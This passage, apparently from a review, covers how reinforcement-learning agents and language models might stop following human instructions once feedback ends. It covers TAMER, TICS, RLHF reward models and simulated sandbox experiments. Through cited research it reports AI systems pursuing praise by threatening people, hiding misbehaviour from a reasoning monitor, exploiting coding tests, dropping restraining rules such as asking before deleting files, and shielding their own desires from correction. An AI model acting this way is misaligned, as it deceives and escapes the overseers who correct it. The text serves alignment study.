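The three methods that faded the teacher's influence multiplied it by 0.98 after each episode, so it halved about every 34 episodes and was down to 13% of its starting value after 100. All three did well, including the one that added the feedback to the reward, so this experiment alone doesn't show that the feedback belongs elsewhere. Knox and Stone also reported each method at the best of several strengths, and someone with a new task wouldn't know which strength was best.

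The comparison also depended on the starting estimates. The table shows results for estimates that started low, at about −120. Guidance helped much less when they started at zero, which is too high in a task where every step gives a reward of −1. The estimate for each action fell when the agent tried it, so the moves the teacher favoured soon looked worse than untried ones. The corridor agent made the same error when its teacher faded out and its estimates for wrong moves stayed too high.

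In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) retested four of the methods in Mountain Car and a pole-balancing task, over a wide range of feedback strengths. The two methods that affected only the choice of action again did best and were less sensitive to the strength. Adding the feedback to the reward made no significant difference in pole balancing, even at its best setting. Adding it to the estimates used for both choosing and learning gave results in between.

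Knox and Stone conclude that a teacher should influence what the agent does and leave its value estimates alone. They think adding the teacher's feedback to the reward did worse because it guides exploration only indirectly. Their conclusion agrees with the second condition for unlearning, though they measured overall performance and didn't look for a drop as the teacher faded.

Another version lets the trainer step in at any time. The agent keeps a number between 0 and 1 for each region of the task, which rises while someone is training it there and decays otherwise. The trainer's influence in a state is proportional to the average of these numbers across the regions that contain the state. The trainer presses a button to start and end each session, so the agent doesn't have to infer what silence means. Between sessions, the agent keeps the model unchanged but gradually relies on it less.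 All the versions tested did better than Sarsa alone, but with three runs each and one of the researchers as trainer, the results are only suggestive.

Letting the model's influence fade corrects the teacher's mistakes, but it also removes behaviour that the teacher wanted and the task doesn't reward. For example, waiting in cell B, as the agent was taught to do, lowers its task return from 1 to 0.9. Suppose the model predicts praise of 1 for waiting and 0 for going on, and its influence starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.98 after each episode. The agent waits only while the influence is above 0.1, so it stops after 114 episodes, even though no estimate was ever wrong. With TAMER alone it would wait forever, but it would also repeat any mistake the teacher had praised. Waiting and such mistakes both lower the task return, so the agent can't use the task reward to tell them apart.

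## Keeping to human instructions after the teaching ends

There is a simple argument for expecting a machine to stop obeying people once they stop rewarding it:

1. The machine follows instructions because following them brings reward.
2. The people who give this reward eventually stop.
3. The machine goes on learning.
4. The machine will therefore learn not to follow instructions.

The argument holds for the corridor agent that waits in cell B for praise. For other machines, any of its premises can be false. An instruction may help the machine with its task, a program may keep giving the reward after the people leave, or the machine may have stopped learning.

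### Instructions that carry information

Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors, one of which hides a task reward of 1. A person who is right 90% of the time tells the agent which door to open and praises it with a reward of 1 if it obeys. The agent's reward estimate settles at 1.9 for obeying and 0.1 for opening the other door. Then the person stops praising the agent but keeps giving directions. The estimate for obeying falls to about 0.9, and the agent still obeys because the directions help it find the task reward.

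The agent obeys the person only as long as the person knows more than it does. If the agent learns to recognise the right door with 99% accuracy, it does better to trust its own judgement when the two disagree.

Other instructions don't help with the task. An agent that has to ask before deleting a file finishes later and earns no extra task reward, so it is in the same position as the agent waiting in B. The worry is therefore stronger for instructions that restrain an agent than for those that help it do its task.

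A machine can even learn what an instruction means from the task. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, built a system called TICS for a robot that detects gestures and treats them as instructions, but isn't told which action each one stands for. One part of the system learns which action to take in each state. Another counts the teacher's gestures in each state and stores the most common one, so the teacher doesn't have to repeat it. A third part learns what the gestures mean, and a fourth determines whether the robot acts on what it has learned about the state or on the gesture.

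The robot learns what a gesture means by copying what it learns about states. When its preference for an action changes in a state, its preference for that action under the remembered gesture changes by the same amount. Suppose the teacher has pointed left in five states, and in each one the robot has turned left once and received feedback of +1. With a learning rate of 0.1, its preference for turning left has risen by 0.1 in each state but by 0.5 for the gesture. If there are four actions, the softmax rule gives turning left a probability of 27% in each of those states and 35% under the gesture. The robot has no preference yet in a sixth state, so if the teacher points left there, the robot acts on the gesture and turns left.

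Najar and colleagues tested TICS in 1,000 simulated training sessions per setting. Each figure is the number of steps within which the learner mastered the task in 99% of the successful sessions.

| What the robot learned from | Sorting objects | Finding the way through a maze |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 2,476 | 25,000 |
| Task reward and instructions | 1,298 | 3,011 |
| Feedback | 503 | 393 |
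| Feedback and instructions | 103 | 39 |

With task reward alone, 716 of the 1,000 sorting sessions never settled on the shortest solution. With instructions added, all of them did.

The robot sometimes misunderstood the teacher. Many squares in the maze had two equally good moves, and the simulated teacher always meant the same one. If the robot had already settled on the other, it attached the wrong meaning to the gesture. When the teacher gave instructions in only half the squares, a robot that learned from task reward needed 67,000 steps, far more than it needed with no instructions. Feedback on every move solved this problem, which didn't arise in a simpler maze with one best move per square. A robot that learns the meaning of instructions from its reward can therefore learn one that works for the task but differs from what the person intended.

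Like COACH, TICS applies the teacher's feedback only to the robot's preferences for actions, so silence doesn't change them. The critic learns from the task reward alone, which removes the second condition for unlearning. In one test, the robot had the task reward, full instructions, and feedback for only 30% of the combinations of state and action. It needed 696 steps for sorting and 429 for the maze. The other 70% had no feedback from the start, so the test doesn't show what happens when a teacher leaves.

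This design can greatly slow the loss of a restraining instruction, but it can't prevent it. Suppose feedback has taught such an agent to wait on 99% of its visits to cell B, and then stops. Going on at once is worth 0.1 more than waiting, so the agent gets a small positive error on the rare visits when it doesn't wait. With the softmax rule, a learning rate of 0.1 and accurate value estimates, the agent takes about 5,400 visits to drop to waiting half the time. This calculation uses average changes, so a single agent could be faster or slower.

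*Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (2021) describes an agent that first learns to follow advice, then uses advice to learn new tasks, and finally trains a policy that performs those tasks without advice. This keeps the agent from depending on the adviser, but it doesn't make the agent obey a new instruction that lowers its reward.

### A reward model in place of the absent person

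Language models, the programs behind chatbots, mostly learn to follow instructions after the people teaching them have stopped giving feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. The language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. A penalty keeps it close to a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage.

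Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, work out the result for a model that can either complete a task or keep to a rule of conduct. After training, the probability that it breaks the rule is

f = f₀e^(bW₁) / [f₀e^(bW₁) + (1 − f₀)e^(bW₂)]

where f₀ is the reference model's probability of breaking the rule, W₁ is the reward model's score for breaking it, W₂ is the score for keeping it, and b is the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. If f₀ is 10%, b is 1 and keeping the rule scores 2 points more, training lowers the probability of a violation to 1.5%.

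After people stop giving feedback, the reward model can still score as many answers as the developers want. Like TAMER's predictions, its scores replace the missing feedback, which removes the third condition for unlearning.

The reward model also preserves its mistakes. If it wrongly scores the violation 3 points higher in an unfamiliar situation, the same formula gives a violation probability of 69%, and further training with a larger b would raise that probability. A live teacher might notice and correct the mistake, but the reward model will give the same wrong score every time.

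It also preserves the judgements of particular people at a particular time. Brennan and colleagues point out that the people who later use the model may judge differently. The same is true of constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the feedback. If users later want a stricter rule, someone has to collect new comparisons or rewrite the principles.

The substitute works only while the developers use it. If they later train the model with an automatic test of whether its software runs, that test may not measure the model's conduct.

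### Frozen models and agents that keep learning

A language model usually keeps the same weights while people use it. Earlier messages in a conversation affect its answers because they are part of its input, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. Such a model can't unlearn an instruction through use, just as the corridor agent with α = 0 can't unlearn its route. Its developers can still train it further and release a new version. Whether that version keeps the conduct they taught earlier depends on whether the later training rewards it.

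In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton propose agents that keep learning for months or years, mainly from the results of their own actions rather than from human data. The reward would come from measurements, such as heart rate and sleep for a user who wants to get fitter, and the user's feedback would adjust how the agent combines them. If the user stops giving feedback, the agent still receives reward, but nobody is correcting that reward, and the agent can keep improving the measurements in ways that don't help the user.

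Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, argues that both continued learning and an end to learning are dangerous for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future machine with broad human-level abilities. He assumes that it will work somewhat like a brain, with one learning process that builds its knowledge of the world and another that adjusts its desires to match a reward signal. Telling such a machine that Kampala is the capital of Uganda would change only its knowledge. If it tried something new and got a high reward, it would want to do it again.

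The longer the second process runs, the more closely the machine's goals match the reward signal, including the signal's flaws. If part of the reward is praise from people, the machine may come to pursue praise by any means, even by threatening those people. Researchers call this specification gaming.

Byrnes thinks that stopping all changes to the machine's desires at a set time, while it keeps learning facts, is too crude a remedy. Stopping early often works in statistics because a program learns the simple, true pattern before it learns the errors in the data. He doubts that a machine would learn the desired motive first, and if it doesn't, there is no good time to stop. "Don't mislead people" may be no simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", and he expects the machine to learn the second sooner because it is tied directly to people's reactions.

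Brennan and colleagues cite a similar result with language models. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

Even a machine with a good motive would face new situations after its desires had stopped changing. Byrnes describes "following instructions" as a bundle of associations that can stop occurring together when something unfamiliar happens. People can then think about the idea again and notice how they feel. A machine whose desires are fixed cannot do this, so it may apply the idea in a way that people find obviously wrong. He calls this the major danger of stopping the teaching too soon, and considers it a minor danger that the result depends on which desires the machine happened to acquire first.

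Byrnes prefers to stop only some updates, and offers human compassion as a possible example. In his account, which he calls oversimplified, part of the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings while those people are present. When they are absent, that part's learning rate drops to zero, but it keeps working, so people don't unlearn compassion every time they are alone. This resembles a learner that skips the update when its teacher gives no signal. Byrnes's account is a hypothesis about the brain, and he doesn't claim to have a design that would do the same for a machine's willingness to follow instructions.

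A capable machine might also protect its desires. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, and a machine could likewise avoid any experience that would change what it wants. This would preserve a willingness to follow instructions, but also a bad motive that people were trying to correct.

One commenter thought the danger of fixed desires was smaller than it looks, because language models can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral questions using what they have absorbed from human culture. Byrnes agreed that current language models are basically fine, which he attributes to their imitation of human writing. But he expects reinforcement learning to influence behaviour more and more, and later systems to stop relying on imitation altogether.

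Another reader doubted the example of compassion. The reader argued that people behave well largely because they depend on others and because others catch and punish offenders, and that at least 1 to 5% would keep choosing to harm strangers for personal gain if nobody could find out. If so, much of people's good conduct would be at risk once the punishment stopped. Byrnes accepted the point but replied that he needs only some people who stay kind without supervision, because they prove that such a mind is possible.

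A third reader suggested raising an AI as people raise children, with a long course of teaching instead of a perfect reward signal. Byrnes replied that no training environment can make up for a bad reward signal. He added that an agent that keeps learning will eventually learn from the real world, which its programmers can't arrange as they arrange its training. This seems to be the strongest reason to take the argument about instructions seriously for the agents that Silver and Sutton propose, since even a teacher who chose every lesson during training has little control over what the agent's later experience rewards.

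### Whether taught conduct survives later training

Brennan and colleagues tested this with a learner that simply counts, and then with small neural networks. The learners faced 144 kinds of situation in which they could complete a task or keep to a rule. In 60 of these, people never rewarded breaking the rule. The learners first trained on people's judgements, in a stage the researchers call socialization. Next, they trained in a "sandbox" where completing the task always brought the reward, even if it meant breaking the rule.

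The counting learner breaks the rule with probability

(1 + n) / (2 + h + n)

where h is the number of times that people rewarded keeping the rule in that situation, and n is the number of times that the sandbox rewarded breaking it. After 100 lessons from people, the probability is about 1%. It takes 100 sandbox lessons to reach one half, so thorough teaching gives lasting protection against a complete reversal.

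It gives much less protection against a first violation. If somebody checks one decision each time the situation occurs, a first violation is more likely than not after about √(2h ln 2) sandbox lessons, which is 12 for h = 100 and 37 for h = 1,000. An early violation is even more likely when there are many copies of the machine. With 100 copies, 1,000 lessons from people and a check on every decision, a violation is more likely than not within 4 sandbox lessons.

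A Q-learning agent with a constant learning rate lacks even this protection, because each update shrinks the influence of everything before it. Brennan and colleagues calculate that a learner whose estimate moves a tenth of the way towards each new result will prefer breaking the rule after at most 7 sandbox lessons, however long people taught it.

The neural networks had about 139 lessons from people in each situation, followed by about 21 in the sandbox. All of them did the same amount of training after each new lesson. Networks without replay trained only on the newest lesson, while those with full replay trained on lessons drawn at random from their whole history. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and others learned to repeat actions that had earned them a reward. The figures give the average probability of breaking the rule in the 60 situations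 where people never rewarded doing so.

| What the network learned | Replay | Before the sandbox | After the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| To predict the rewarded action | None | Under 0.7% | 99.9% |
| To predict the rewarded action | Full | Under 0.1% | 12% |
| To repeat its rewarded actions | None | About 0% | 100% |
| To repeat its rewarded actions | Full | At most 0.01% | At most 0.01% |

The 12% is about what we would expect, because sandbox lessons made up 13% of the history by the end, and a network that predicts rewards learns roughly that share. A network that repeats rewarded actions chooses whichever action has earned more reward, so it still followed the rule.

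Replay delayed the change but did not prevent it. In a longer test, the predicting network with full replay broke the rule half the time after 129 sandbox lessons per situation. Without replay, the reversal took one lesson, even after nearly 1,400 lessons from people. Networks that replayed only their latest 2,000 lessons changed much faster than those that replayed the latest 20,000.

A long memory also preserves bad lessons, as it did for the robot that kept using a departed user's gap in the wall. When training began in the sandbox, with about 14 lessons per situation, the predicting network with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 lessons from people. Without replay, the same network broke it less than 10% of the time after about 30 lessons from people. A fixed prohibition has a similar drawback because later training can't weaken it, even if the rule is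 wrong.

Switching learning off after the human phase would have prevented the sandbox from changing the networks, but it wouldn't have guaranteed that they kept to the rule. Brennan and colleagues also tested networks straight after that phase in situations where completing the task was worth up to twice as much as in any lesson. The networks that repeated rewarded actions had always kept to the rule at familiar values. At the highest value, they broke it 69% of the time if they had used replay and 83% if they had not. The predicting networks broke it 8 to 9% of the time. This is a small example of the danger Byrnes sees in fixed desires.

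These networks had only two hidden layers of 32 units, and most results are averages over five runs. The results also depend on the sandbox having rewarded violations. If it had rewarded neither action, the predicting network would have had nothing to learn from and wouldn't have changed. The other network compares each reward with a running average of recent ones, so a reward of zero would at first have weakened its choice to keep to the rule, but only slightly if the network was already almost certain what to do.

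Evidence from language models has the same limitation. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that models drift back towards their original training when developers train them further. Models trained on desirable answers quickly lost much of the improvement when the researchers then trained them on undesirable ones. Brennan and colleagues cite a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which models trained to exploit coding tests also behaved badly in unrelated safety tasks. The bug-fixing models of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, lost some skill on retired tasks while training on others.

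| Study | What happened after the teaching | Why the behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| Brennan and colleagues | Breaking the rule brought reward | Opposing reward |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Exploiting tests brought reward | Opposing reward |
| Ji and colleagues | Models trained on undesirable answers | Opposing examples |
| Liu and colleagues | Models trained on other tasks | Forgetting |

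None of these studies tested a model that kept practising the taught behaviour after its reward had simply stopped, so they don't show that losing the reward is enough to remove the behaviour. They do show that later training can remove good behaviour, which is reason enough for developers to keep rewarding it or to replay earlier training.

Brennan and colleagues propose to repeat their experiment, with and without replay, on a language model that has to choose between goals and rules. The sandbox would again reward task completion. To test the argument about instructions, they would need to add a condition in which the model receives the same instructions as before, keeps learning, and gets no reward for following or ignoring them. Comparing this model with a frozen copy given the same instructions would show whether any decline in following them came from learning.
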